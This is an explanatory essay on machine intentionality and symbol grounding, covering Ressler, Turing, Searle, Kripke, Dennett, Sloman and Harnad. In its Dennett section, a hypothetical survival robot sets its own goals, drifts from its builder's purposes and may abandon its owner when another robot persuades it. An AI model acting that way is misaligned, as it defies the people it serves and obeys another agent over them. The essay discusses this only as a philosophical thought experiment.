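# Can a machine mean something its designers do not understand, and can they learn what it means?

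## What does it mean for a machine to mean something its designers do not understand?

A machine that learns can come to sort things or use signals in ways its designers did not plan and cannot put into words. Philosophers have not settled whether such a machine means anything by what it does, and engineers face the practical question of whether a person could find out what it means.

Ressler (2003), in *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, imagined a neural network, a web of simple units with numerical connections between them, that receives readings from smells and has four output units, A to D. Nobody specifies what any unit stands for. The connections start at random, so a given smell happens to excite one output more than the others. That output suppresses the others, and the training procedure strengthens the connections that excited it. After enough smells, the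 network has divided them among its outputs. The maker can guess, by holding food in front of the sensor, that A goes with bacon, B with ham and C with pork chops, but Ressler marked D only with a question mark.

D may have no settled role, since this kind of training can leave an output without one. But suppose D responds reliably to some smells and not to others, and its maker sniffs all the smells it responds to and finds nothing they share. D then seems to mean something its maker does not know, but whether it does depends on how we understand "means" and "does not know" here.

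### Aboutness, and where a thing gets it

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. Speaks (2007) gives everyday examples in *Intentionality*. A belief about the weather in South Bend is about that city, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. Despite its name, the property has no special connection to intending. A person's desire for bacon is about bacon whether or not she intends to fry any.

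The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as a power of minds and mental states, and extends it to words and pictures that people use to convey what they think. Speaks warns against building minds into the definition, because the claim that all and only mental states are about things, which goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano in 1874, is substantive and could be false. A definition that doesn't mention minds suits the smell network better, because it leaves open whether a thing needs a mind to be about something.

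Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it picks out. Content is what a word, a state or a message expresses or represents. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals, but telling someone that a dog has a heart is not telling her that it has a kidney. A word can also have content but no reference. Speaks notes that "Zeus" is supposed to refer to something but doesn't. Even a complete list of the smells that excite output D would therefore not settle its content. If everything smoky in the maker's kitchen is also salty, the same list fits both "smoky" and "salty".

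A concept is a way of sorting or thinking of things that a thinker can reuse in new cases. A child who has the concept of a dog can apply it to a breed she has never seen before.

For machines, the most important distinction concerns where aboutness, or intentionality, comes from. The blue line on a map of South Bend is about the St. Joseph River because people who draw and read maps treat it that way. Its intentionality is derived, because it depends on people assigning or interpreting it. A thought about the river seems to be about the river without anyone assigning or interpreting its meaning. If so, its intentionality is original. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), a site of short introductory essays, credits the distinction to John Searle and applies it to Google Translate. The Chinese characters that the program produces for horses seem to be about horses, but defenders of the distinction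 hold that this is only because people give them that meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that a sound is a word only if a speaker, or perhaps a community, has given it meaning.

A machine can easily have derived intentionality that its designers do not understand. An engineer who reads no Chinese can build a printer that prints a Chinese sentence about horses. Readers of Chinese supply the meaning, so the engineer's ignorance makes no difference. D is a harder case because no community of readers gives the signal a meaning. If all intentionality in machines is derived, as Searle holds, then D means nothing until somebody reads it, and its maker has nothing to find out. If teleosemantics is right, a state's content depends on the function for which selection or learning kept it, so D may have a meaning that its maker has missed.

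### Writing a program and training one

A hand-written program could hardly mean something its designer does not understand. Ressler describes a toy conversation program made of a few fixed rules. If the question is "Do you like bacon?", it prints "Yes, very much so." If the question is "Why?", it prints a sentence about aggression and terrorism, which its author had meant as a follow-up to a question on current affairs. A user who asks the program why it likes bacon therefore gets a reply about foreign policy. The reply is absurd, but anyone who reads the rules can see what went wrong, since a person typed every reply.

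The designers of a learning system choose the data it learns from, the objective (a numerical score for how well it does), and the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect). They do not choose the weights, the numbers on the connections, which usually start out random. The training procedure feeds in some examples, computes the score, nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. The smell network follows a simpler rule that only reinforces the winning output, but there too the designer sets up a process that determines the weights.

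A weight also doesn't do the job of a line in a program, because each weight contributes to many outputs at once, some more than others. Ressler points out that adding just one output would mean training the network to different weights throughout. So there is no place to look up how the network represents bacon, as one could look up the rule for "Why?".

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Its designers collect an enormous amount of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In a later phase, called post-training, people or other programs rate the model's answers, or check them if the task has a verifiable solution, and further training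 makes the better answers more likely. Efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's international scientific assessment.

No one writes down in either phase what a word should mean to the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the result in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), writing that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

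### Three ways of not understanding

To say that designers do not understand what a machine means can describe three different predicaments, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the machine has a concept that its designers also have, but they don't know which one it is. Output A responds to bacon. It may be tracking bacon, smoke or salt, and if bacon is the only smoky or salty thing in the kitchen, it will respond the same way whichever it tracks. The designers can look for the matching concept by holding a smoked mackerel up to the sensor.

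Alternatively, the designers may lack the concept but be able to acquire it. Suppose that D responds to an early stage in the spoiling of fat, which cooks have never named because they notice nothing until the fat is plainly rancid. The maker would not find D's meaning among the words she already has. She would have to learn to recognise this stage, much as a novice learns to recognise corked wine, and she might learn it from the machine.

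Or the makers may never be able to learn the concept. D might divide smells along a boundary that depends on hundreds of readings at once and has no shorter description, so that no person could hold it in mind or develop a feel for it. This would be very hard to establish. A maker who has failed for ten years to grasp D has shown that D is difficult, but might still succeed in the eleventh year or with a better teacher. Anyone who claims that people could never learn D also needs an argument about human limits.

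Whether designers intended a behaviour is a separate question from whether they understand it. Nobody planned for output A to go with bacon, but the maker may understand it perfectly well once she has run her tests. Ressler mentions a programmer who succeeds by accident because a bug supplies the factor that the design was missing. Nobody intended the bug, but a programmer who finds it can read it like any other line. Designers can also get what they intended without understanding how it works. A team that trains a network on labelled scans to detect a disease may get exactly the detector it wanted and have no idea which feature of the scans the network relies on. So a model doing something its makers never asked for is not, by itself, evidence that they cannot understand it.

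Knowing what a signal means is also different from knowing the mechanism that produces it. People know what their friends mean by "bacon" while knowing almost nothing about their friends' brains. Conversely, an engineer could see every weight in the smell network and still not know what D means. Anthropic's admission that it does not know how its models do most of what they do is primarily about mechanism. Whether it also fails to know what the models mean is a separate question, and the answer could differ from word to word.

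### Three grades of success

Suppose the maker tries to learn what D means. She could succeed to different degrees, so a claim that she has succeeded is of little use unless it specifies the degree.

The least demanding grade is reference. Once the maker decides to call whatever sets D off "the D smell", she can talk about it, wonder where it comes from and hold false beliefs about it, even if she can't recognise it. People refer to things in this way all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava has a belief about the French politician Lionel Jospin although she has never seen him. Because reference requires so little, the maker could refer even to a concept that no human will ever grasp. But if D turns out to track nothing in particular, "the D smell" refers to nothing, just as "Zeus" does.

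Correct use requires more. A kitchen hand might spend a month sniffing samples while watching D's readings, until he can sort new samples as D would, even when the machine is switched off. He can then use "the D smell" correctly but may still have no idea what the samples have in common.

Understanding is the grade at which a person grasps the concept itself. Someone who knows that D responds to fat in the early stages of spoiling can explain why a sample belongs, and she expects old butter to smell the same. She can also tell when D has misclassified a sample. The kitchen hand cannot, because his only standard is agreement with D.

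### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace gave a reason to think that the problem could not arise, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its users had to know the sequence of operations, but not the answers. She observed that they might invent a series at will, set the Engine to work on it, and obtain numbers that they would not otherwise have thought of. If the same is true of every machine, there seems to be little room for one to mean something its makers do not understand, because they must understand an order before they can give it.

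The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in his paper on whether machines can think. He said she had described the machines she had evidence about. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have mimicked any other machine that works in discrete steps. If one of those machines can think for itself, the Engine could have been programmed to do so too, though nobody at the time had to claim that it could.

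Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first is that machines never do anything really new. He replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second is that machines never take us by surprise. He replied that they surprised him frequently, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry. He thought people who found this impossible were assuming that a mind which takes in a fact sees all its consequences at once. His point is sound, but it is a weak reply to Lovelace, who had already allowed that the Engine could produce unexpected numbers. Turing did not expect it to silence his critic either, because the critic would attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised.

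Turing gave a stronger reply in his last section. He proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. In a simple version, a punishment would make whatever the machine had just done less likely to recur, and a reward would make it more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The designers of such a machine understand the order they give it, which is a fixed rule for learning. But its behaviour comes to depend on other rules, which learning revises. Modern training has the same division between the training procedure and the weights it produces.

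Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it, even if he can predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought that Lovelace's principle "appears strange" when applied to learning machines.

Turing also saw that a teacher conveys little by reward and punishment alone, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that a learning machine needs other channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher can give orders. The same limit applies to machines that develop their own ways of sorting. A designer who supplies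 only a score tells the machine very little, so any fine distinctions it draws must owe a good deal to the data and to its initial structure.

Turing has proved right that the teacher would be ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, and Anthropic's sentence about inscrutable strategies comes close to repeating his. But we can understand what a pupil says without knowing what goes on inside it, as we do with most human pupils. Turing was more guarded about meaning. He wrote that a machine can draw a false conclusion, as opposed to suffering a mechanical fault, only when its output signals have some meaning attached to them, but he did not say who must attach it. He also allowed that one might call an equation the subject matter of the machine solving it, a phrase that seemed to him to mean something, "at least to the people who deal with it". These remarks are compatible with all of a machine's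 intentionality being derived or with some of it being original, and his case against Lovelace does not require him to choose.

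## Does whatever a machine means come from its makers?

Turing left open who has to attach a meaning to a machine's signals. A long-standing answer is that people do, usually the people who built the machine, so any meaning it has comes from them.

### Samuel's reply to Wiener

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel gave this answer in 1960, in a dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the dispute began with a speech that Wiener gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959 and published a few months later. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it.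 Wiener warned that machines that learn may develop strategies nobody foresaw, and do so at rates that "baffle their programmers".

Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, but he still replied that a machine has no will and that, rare malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

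The clause about subsidiary intentions lets Samuel say more than Lovelace did. A draughts program written to win may try to trap a particular king. Samuel never thought about that king, but he wanted the program to win, and trapping the king is a way of winning, so it is natural to call the aim his. This is much less natural when the rules produce behaviour the programmer would have rejected. If a program that scores points for keeping its pieces learns to prolong every game indefinitely, its programmer has caused the behaviour, but it would be odd to say that he intended it. Samuel's argument shows that a machine's aims result from what the programmer did, but not that they are the programmer's own aims, which is what he needed to show.

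Samuel was also talking about intentions in the everyday sense, but aboutness covers more than that. A messenger whose employer sends her on an errand can still form her own belief that the road has flooded. Similarly, a machine might get all its goals from its makers and still represent things they never thought of.

Samuel still held this view twenty years later. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines were those of our own stupidity in material form, not those of "an independent will". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was "still valid" even though computers had become far more complex since then, but he offered no new argument for it.

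### The Chinese room

John Searle gave the view its best-known philosophical support in his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other Chinese writing. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands nothing of the conversation. A computer running a program with the same rules does only what he does, so running the program doesn't make it understand the conversation either.

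Critics answered that Searle is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that, shut up in the robot's head, he would not know that some of his slips came from the camera and that others moved the arms. He added that by asking for a connection to the world, these critics had given up the claim that running a program is enough.

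Searle wrote that the intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". Later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he used three sentences about thirst to distinguish three cases. "I am thirsty" reports a state that is about drinking regardless of how anyone interprets it. Searle called such intentionality intrinsic (original, in this reference's terms). The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" is about thirst because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes no intentionality at all. We say it because the lawn behaves a little as if it wanted water. Searle called this as-if intentionality and insisted that it isn't a kind of intentionality.

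Output D of the smell network falls into the as-if category because its maker has not used it to mean anything. It only behaves as if it recognised something. She can find out what triggers D, but on Searle's view she then chooses what it means.

The Chinese room argument applies equally whether a programmer wrote the rules or a training procedure produced them. Searle could do a trained network's arithmetic by hand, given enough paper, and still understand no Chinese. At most, the argument shows that a program is not enough for understanding. Because it doesn't depend on where the rules came from, it doesn't show that a machine's meaning comes from its makers. Understanding might also require a human interpreter, a history, a body, or some physical property of brains. Searle favoured the last. He granted that machines can think, because he took brains to be machines, and he allowed that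 an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, but he never said how to tell which powers those are.

### Kripke on machines that malfunction

An argument that does mention designers appears in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke was setting out a sceptical problem that he found in Wittgenstein, and he introduced it with an invented operation called "quus":

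x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57, so all her past answers fit both plus and quus. What makes it true that she meant plus all along? One might say that she was disposed to answer "68 + 57" with 125, whether or not anyone asked. She would then be like an adding machine, whose construction determines its answers to sums that nobody has yet entered.

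Kripke replied that a machine's construction does not settle which function it computes. An actual machine is finite, so some numbers are too large for it to handle, whereas addition covers them all. It can also malfunction, as when wires melt or gears slip. Suppose a machine answers 5 to "68 + 57" because a wire melts whenever a number reaches 57. It may be a faulty adding machine. But someone who wanted a machine for quus might have put that wire there on purpose, and then the machine is working as intended. The two machines could be physically identical. Kripke concluded that only the designer's intentions determine what counts as a malfunction, and that without them the machine's behaviour does not determine a function.

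He had in mind a machine built to a specification. Suppose instead that training fixed the behaviour. The designer feeds a network pairs of numbers, all below 57, and scores each set of weights by its total squared error:

S = sum, over all training pairs, of (network's answer − true sum)².

A network that computes plus gets a perfect score of zero, and so does one that computes quus. We can't tell from the score whether the answer 5 to "68 + 57" is a mistake, because no training pair used numbers that large. The designer can tell us, because she wanted a machine that adds, including sums she never used in training. Kripke's point therefore still holds for any trained network whose designers know what they want from it. A specification used to both set the standard for right answers and explain how the machine arrived at its answers. With a trained network, the designer's wish still sets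 the standard but doesn't explain how the network arrives at its answers.

The maker had no such wish for D. The maker wanted the network to sort smells somehow, and had no view about which smells belonged together. If designers' intentions are the only source of a standard, nothing D does can be a mistake, and it makes no sense to ask which smells D is *supposed* to respond to. Anyone who thinks D can misfire must find the standard somewhere else. A list of the smells that shaped D will not supply it, because a finite list fits many rules, just as the person's past sums did. They would also have to say what the shaping was for. Theories that base content on selection are attempts to say this.

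Kripke's argument supports Samuel's side less than it seems to, because Kripke's sceptic makes the same case against people. The sceptic argues that nothing in the designer's past behaviour, dispositions or inner experience settles that she meant plus by "adding", so her intention to build an adding machine is in doubt too. The conclusion that machines get their functions from people therefore assumes that people mean something determinate. Kripke's Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact that would settle what someone means and instead describes when a community counts her as meaning plus, which is roughly when her answers keep agreeing with everyone else's. A community could treat a machine as it treats a pupil, correcting its answers, and the designer would have no special authority over what the machine meant.

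### Ressler's programmer

Ressler asked how a programmer's own intentionality affects a machine while she is making it, whereas philosophers usually ask whether a finished machine has intentionality. To write an intelligent program by hand, he argued, a programmer must inspect her own idea of bacon, for example, in detail, treat it as an object and write it out in code. Whatever the program then seems to think about bacon is a projection of what she thinks. Neural networks could in principle avoid this projection, because the programmer builds only a system in which intentionality might arise by itself. Ressler concluded that current practice did not avoid it.

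Ressler was objecting to the philosopher Paul Churchland's remark that training had given a face-recognising network "a family of rudimentary concepts". He considered a simpler case, a variant of the smell network with three outputs. The programmer decides that output A will stand for bacon, B for ham and C for pork chops. She collects readings from many samples, labels each with the right answer, and adjusts the weights until the network sorts them all correctly. If the training has worked, the network will then recognise a Virginia ham that was not among the samples.

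Ressler traced the problem to the programmer's decision, "Let node A represent bacon." The programmer could have assigned bacon to B and ham to A, and the weights further inside the network would have come out much the same. So nothing in the network determines which label A gets. Training then reinforces the label with samples that the programmer has already sorted by her own concept of bacon. Ressler conceded that training also gives the label some foundation, since A comes to respond to bacon, whereas a variable called "bacon" in a hand-written program responds to nothing. But he thought the label still depended enough on the programmer's choice to cast doubt on any claim that the network had concepts of its own.

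Ressler also had more specific doubts. One output unit carries the whole concept, although nobody thinks a single neuron in a person's head stands for bacon. Churchland himself had said the output units were there for the researchers' convenience. The programmer also chooses which alternatives the network must distinguish. A network that distinguishes only the letters of the alphabet has never had to tell an A from a comma, a triangle or a smiley face, so what it has learned about A depends on the programmer's list. If adding one item to the list changes every weight, the concepts before and after may not be comparable. Ressler admitted that this might not matter if researchers found the same concept in networks trained on many different lists.

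Finally, two networks could differ only in their labels. Suppose someone trains a network to classify moral acts and it ends up, by coincidence, with the same weights as the one for pork. Should we conclude that moral acts have the same conceptual structure as pork products? Ressler thought this coincidence unlikely but possible, and inferred that a network's structure does not determine what it is about.

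A self-organising network avoids most of this, since nobody labels its outputs or sorts its samples. Ressler agreed that such a system does "quite a bit of work on its own". But the programmer still has to interpret the result, as when she holds up some bacon and concludes that A represents it. Suppose she then replaces the smell sensor with a microphone and leaves the weights unchanged. A might become active whenever a baritone sings, and by the same reasoning she would conclude that A represents a baritone voice. The network handles only numbers, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether they came from smells or sounds. Ressler concluded that the difference in content comes from the interpreter.

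Moving to more abstract concepts would not solve the programmer's problem either. She might feed the network stock prices, but prices exist only within human practices, so people would already have given the data meaning. If she instead added layers designed to build higher concepts out of raw smells, the design would follow her own understanding of those concepts.

These arguments differ in strength, and the one about labels proves too little. A child also learns "bacon" from people who already sort the world into bacon and other things. Ressler mentions that his parents taught him the word, but nobody infers that his thoughts about bacon are really theirs. We need to separate what *caused* a thing to have its meaning from what the meaning *depends on* now. The blue line would no longer be about the river if everyone forgot how to read maps, but Ressler could still want bacon if his parents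 forgot all about it. The label "bacon" on output A is like the blue line. The network's learned response to bacon is not obviously like it, since the response would remain even if everyone who had worked on the project died.

The argument from interpretation has a different weakness. The programmer must interpret A to learn what it represents, just as a doctor must interpret a rash to learn that a patient has measles, but the patient had measles before the doctor saw the rash. Interpreting A would give it a meaning only if it had none already, and whether it had one is the point in dispute.

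The baritone is the best of Ressler's cases, because it is meant to show that there is no meaning in the machine to find. It does show that the weights have no content by themselves, but we could say the same of a brain's connections if we ignored the eyes and nose. After the switch, we could say that A now represents baritones, or that it still represents bacon, because smells shaped it, and is mistaken each time a baritone sings. Ressler did not consider the second description, and without ruling it out he cannot conclude that only the interpreter makes the difference.

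### Would it help to watch the machine behave?

As a remedy, Ressler proposed that the programmer stop reading values off output units and instead give the network a body, real or simulated, whose behaviour she can observe. He argued that we recognise concepts in other people by watching what they do. If I see someone pick out the bacon, I compare this with how I would pick it out and check my judgement against everybody else's, and nobody accuses me of projecting my own meaning onto that person. The concept would still lie in the network's connections, and behaviour would show researchers which ones to examine.

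The network would have to start untrained, even in how to move its limbs, or it would again reflect its engineers' ideas. Ressler predicted that such a robot would flail about, breaking laboratory equipment and perhaps hurting a researcher, and that it might never stop. Animals learn because some things please them and others hurt them, but a programmer who builds in pleasure and pain is again deciding what matters to the machine. Even if the robot did learn, researchers might not be able to interpret its internal data.

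The remedy works well in the baritone case. A robot that finds the bacon, fries it and leaves the singer alone is dealing with bacon. Someone could still describe its behaviour perversely, but not just by changing a label. A simulated body is less useful than Ressler supposed, because the bacon in a virtual kitchen is also a set of numbers, and it is bacon because the programmer says so. She could rename the kitchen a concert hall without changing any of the numbers. Ressler had removed the programmer's meaning from the outputs, but the simulated world still depends on it.

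Kripke's problem also remains. What the robot has done so far fits more than one concept, and more behaviour would rule out some alternatives but not all. Searle had also rejected the robot reply twenty years earlier. Ressler thought his proposal might win Searle over, because Searle spoke more favourably of neural networks than of hand-written programs. But the proposal doesn't explain why a man doing the network's arithmetic inside the robot would understand any more than before.

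Ressler's method faces a more serious difficulty when a machine means something its designers do not understand, because the observer must compare the machine's behaviour with her own use of the concept. This works for bacon. But suppose the robot throws away certain pieces of meat and keeps others, and no cook can see the difference. The behaviour shows the robot's maker that something about the discarded meat matters to the robot, which is more than a flickering output could show. However, she has no concept of her own to compare it with, so she cannot interpret it the way she recognises bacon in other people's behaviour. Ressler designed his method to keep the programmer's concepts out of the machine, but it works only if she already has the right concept.

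### Dennett's coin machine and survival robot

Daniel Dennett discussed a case much like the switched sensor some years earlier, in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). His example is a drinks machine, built in the United States, that enters an internal state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Q means, roughly, "that is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, and then the machine has made an error. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where there is a coin, the quarter-balboa, that the machine cannot distinguish from an American quarter. If its new owner installs it because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q comes to mean "that is a quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and an American quarter now causes an error. Dennett says there may be no fact about what Q meant when the machine arrived in Panama, before anyone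 had chosen it for its new job.

So far Searle could agree, because in his view a drinks machine has only derived intentionality, and its meaning can change with its owner's purposes. Dennett's next example was meant to make that response harder to defend. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. The capsule needs power and protection for hundreds of years. You could bury it somewhere promising, but if conditions changed it would be stuck there. It is safer to put it inside a robot that can move about, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, and you won't be awake to advise it. So you would have to design it to assess its own situation and set its own goals, including how to deal with other people's robots competing for the same fuel.

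All these goals derive from yours, since you built the robot to keep you alive, but they may come to differ greatly from them. The robot may spend a century on a project you would have thought foolish. Another robot may persuade it to take up a different mission, and it may abandon you. By Samuel's reasoning, even if the robot leaves you to die, its intentions are still yours or subsidiary to yours.

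Dennett then pointed out that we are in the robot's position. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he described living bodies as survival machines for genes. Natural selection produced brains that could set their own goals because no fixed set of instructions would have preserved the genes in all circumstances. Our goals have drifted too, as the use of contraception shows. If the robot's intentionality is only derived because the robot was designed to help something else survive, then ours is only derived as well. Dennett accepted this conclusion. He thought that human meaning is real even though it comes from natural selection, and that no other kind exists. Samuel had said that his opponents must either believe in magic or think people are as mechanical as machines, and Dennett accepted the second option.

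### Searle's answer

Searle denied that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection. A map gets its meaning from people who have thoughts about rivers, but evolution has no thoughts and so cannot give anything meaning. He argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that even when we describe biological functions, we add something of our own. The heart would circulate blood even if nobody were looking, but we say that this is what the heart is *for*, and that a heart that fails to do it has gone wrong, because we already care about survival. On this view, Dennett's "purposes" of natural selection are only as-if purposes, like the lawn's thirst. Searle also thought that not all meaning can be derived, since derived meaning has to originate somewhere. In his view, human thoughts are about things because of what goes on in human brains.

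This does break the parallel, because the robot's owner wanted something and our genes did not. Dennett can still reply that the regress need not end in a state that has its meaning all at once and by its own nature. Meaning might have developed in small steps from processes that had none, as life did from chemicals that were not alive. Searle's objection that evolution has no thoughts doesn't rule this out. Dennett's reply depends on whether a process without thoughts can set a real standard of success and failure, which Searle denied and proponents of teleosemantics accept.

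Searle's answer also seriously weakens the traditional view. Suppose an engineer assembled an exact physical duplicate of a human being for a definite purpose. On Searle's account, the duplicate would have intrinsic intentionality, since her brain would have the same causal powers as anyone's. Her thoughts would be her own even though she had a maker. A desktop computer that came together by chance in a scrapyard would have no intrinsic intentionality, despite having no maker. So even for Searle, being made of the wrong stuff or organised in the wrong way is what prevents a machine from meaning something, not having a maker. The two opponents agree on this point, and neither supports Samuel's inference that the programmer's role makes whatever the machine means the programmer's own.

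Dennett's examples remove one reason for thinking that a machine cannot have a meaning unknown to its makers, but they do not show that any existing machine has one. The coin machine means very little, and what it does mean depends heavily on its owner. The survival robot is a much better candidate, but it is imaginary, and the abilities that make it one are stipulated by Dennett.

### Sloman on symbols that a machine uses for itself

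In a 1985 conference paper, "What enables a machine to understand?", Aaron Sloman argued that a suitably programmed computer can use symbols that the computer itself understands. He began with computers that nobody would call intelligent. Every computer has a memory divided into numbered locations, and its instructions contain patterns that stand for those locations. When a fetch instruction contains the pattern for location 2,048, the machine fetches what is stored there. Sloman counted this as a simple case of a machine using a symbol to refer to something.

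Suppose the author of a weather program has named one variable "rain". If she renames it "bacon" throughout, the program runs exactly as before, so the word "rain" carried meaning only for her. But if she changes the number of the location from which the machine fetches the value, the machine fetches something else. The number affects what the machine does whether or not anyone reads it. Ressler's argument is convincing because his labels on output units are like the name "rain", but it does not follow that everything in a machine is like that.

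Sloman thought of human understanding as a collection of abilities, some of which even ordinary computers have. He did not claim that a machine that can find its own memory locations understands as people do. He argued that once we have said which of these abilities a machine has and which it lacks, whether it *really* understands depends on how we define the word, though an ethical question about such machines would remain.

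Searle would object that the machine refers to nothing, and that we merely describe some of its voltage changes as fetching. Kripke's question also applies, because if a fault sends the machine to location 2,049 instead of 2,048, it has made a mistake only relative to what the designer intended. Location 2,048 is also inside the machine, where a wire can connect the symbol to the thing it refers to. Bacon is outside the machine, and Sloman's simplest cases do not show how a machine could refer to it.

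Still, his approach suggests that the maker can investigate what the rest of the machine does with D. In Ressler's diagram, it does very little. When D is active, it suppresses the other outputs, and a person looks at the result. Even if certain smells regularly produce such a signal, it is a poor candidate for something that has a meaning of the machine's own. D could instead be connected to a robot so that, when D is active, the robot opens a window, drops the meat and sniffs the next piece more carefully. The machine would then be using the signal to deal with the meat. Ressler wanted behaviour so that the programmer would have something better to observe. A stronger reason is that behaviour gives the signal a use outside the network, even when no one is there to observe it.

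## Can training give an internal state a meaning that nobody assigned?

If a robot throws meat away whenever D is active, D has a use. To have a meaning, D must also represent something and be capable of misrepresenting it. Nobody gave D a subject or a standard of correctness, so training would have to supply both.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a computer handles by their shapes alone could have a meaning of their own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar position, but they already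 knew a language and something about the world. Such a computer has neither kind of knowledge.

His solution began with the senses. A machine with a camera can store copies of the shapes that horses cast on it, and by laying one copy over another it can judge how alike two horses look. That doesn't yet let it recognise a horse, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. For that, it needs a detector that keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse them with. Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn such a detector from examples, with feedback about the right names. Once the machine has detectors for horses and for stripes, it can combine their names:

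zebra = horse & stripes

A machine that had never met a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

Harnad did not think that a detector means anything on its own. He wrote that the name "horse" is only an arbitrary response that the machine reliably makes to horses until the name can combine with other names into statements. By this standard, D would mean nothing yet, however reliably it responded to a smell. But Harnad described only how a machine could connect a name to horses, not what would make the name wrong when a mule sets off the detector.

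### The ban on imported meaning

Harnad's network learns from feedback about names, so somebody must already know the names. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) proposes a test that rules out such help, called the zero semantical commitment condition. Designers may not build meanings into the machine, and nobody may supply them from outside. The machine may have sensors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these already involves meaning.

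Taddeo and Floridi applied the test to eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them failed. Several relied on a teacher. Paul Davidsson's learning program needed examples a person had already sorted, or descriptions the programmer had selected. Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn simulated nine agents, eight of which learned words for coloured patches from a ninth that had the whole vocabulary from the start. In Paulina Varshavskaya's work with Kismet, a robotic head, the trainer held up a green object and said "green".

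Other researchers let the machine find its own categories but gave it a purpose. Michael Mayo's machine would form whatever categories helped with its tasks, and Ron Sun's would learn from rewards by trial and error. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the programmer had chosen the tasks and the rewards. Sun also suggested that machines might evolve the necessary abilities, but then the programmer would choose the formula that determines which machines survive.

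Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen tried to do without a teacher. Their robot plotted its distance from an object against time and grouped its movements by the shape of the curve, which separated chasing an object from fleeing it. Taddeo and Floridi replied that the graph and its conventions came from the programmer. They also rejected Paul Vogt's approach, in which robots played naming games of the kind Luc Steels developed, because Vogt defined a symbol as something that already has a meaning. The games could therefore spread meanings between robots, but left the origin of those meanings unexplained.

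The ban would also exclude Ressler's smell network. Taddeo and Floridi argued that a self-organising network needs built-in biases, and that a person must check afterwards whether its groupings make sense. The point about checking is weak, because checking a grouping doesn't create it. The point about biases is stronger, but it applies to any learner, including a child, who is born with biases and learns words from people who know them. Taddeo and Floridi accepted such help for humans but not for machines, because they wanted to know how meaning could begin where there had been none.

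That condition is fair for a theory of how meaning begins, but too strict for deciding whether a machine can mean something its designers did not assign. A programmer who rewards a robot for keeping its battery charged has chosen its goal but has not told it what a socket looks like. Müller (2015) argued in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can satisfy the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution.

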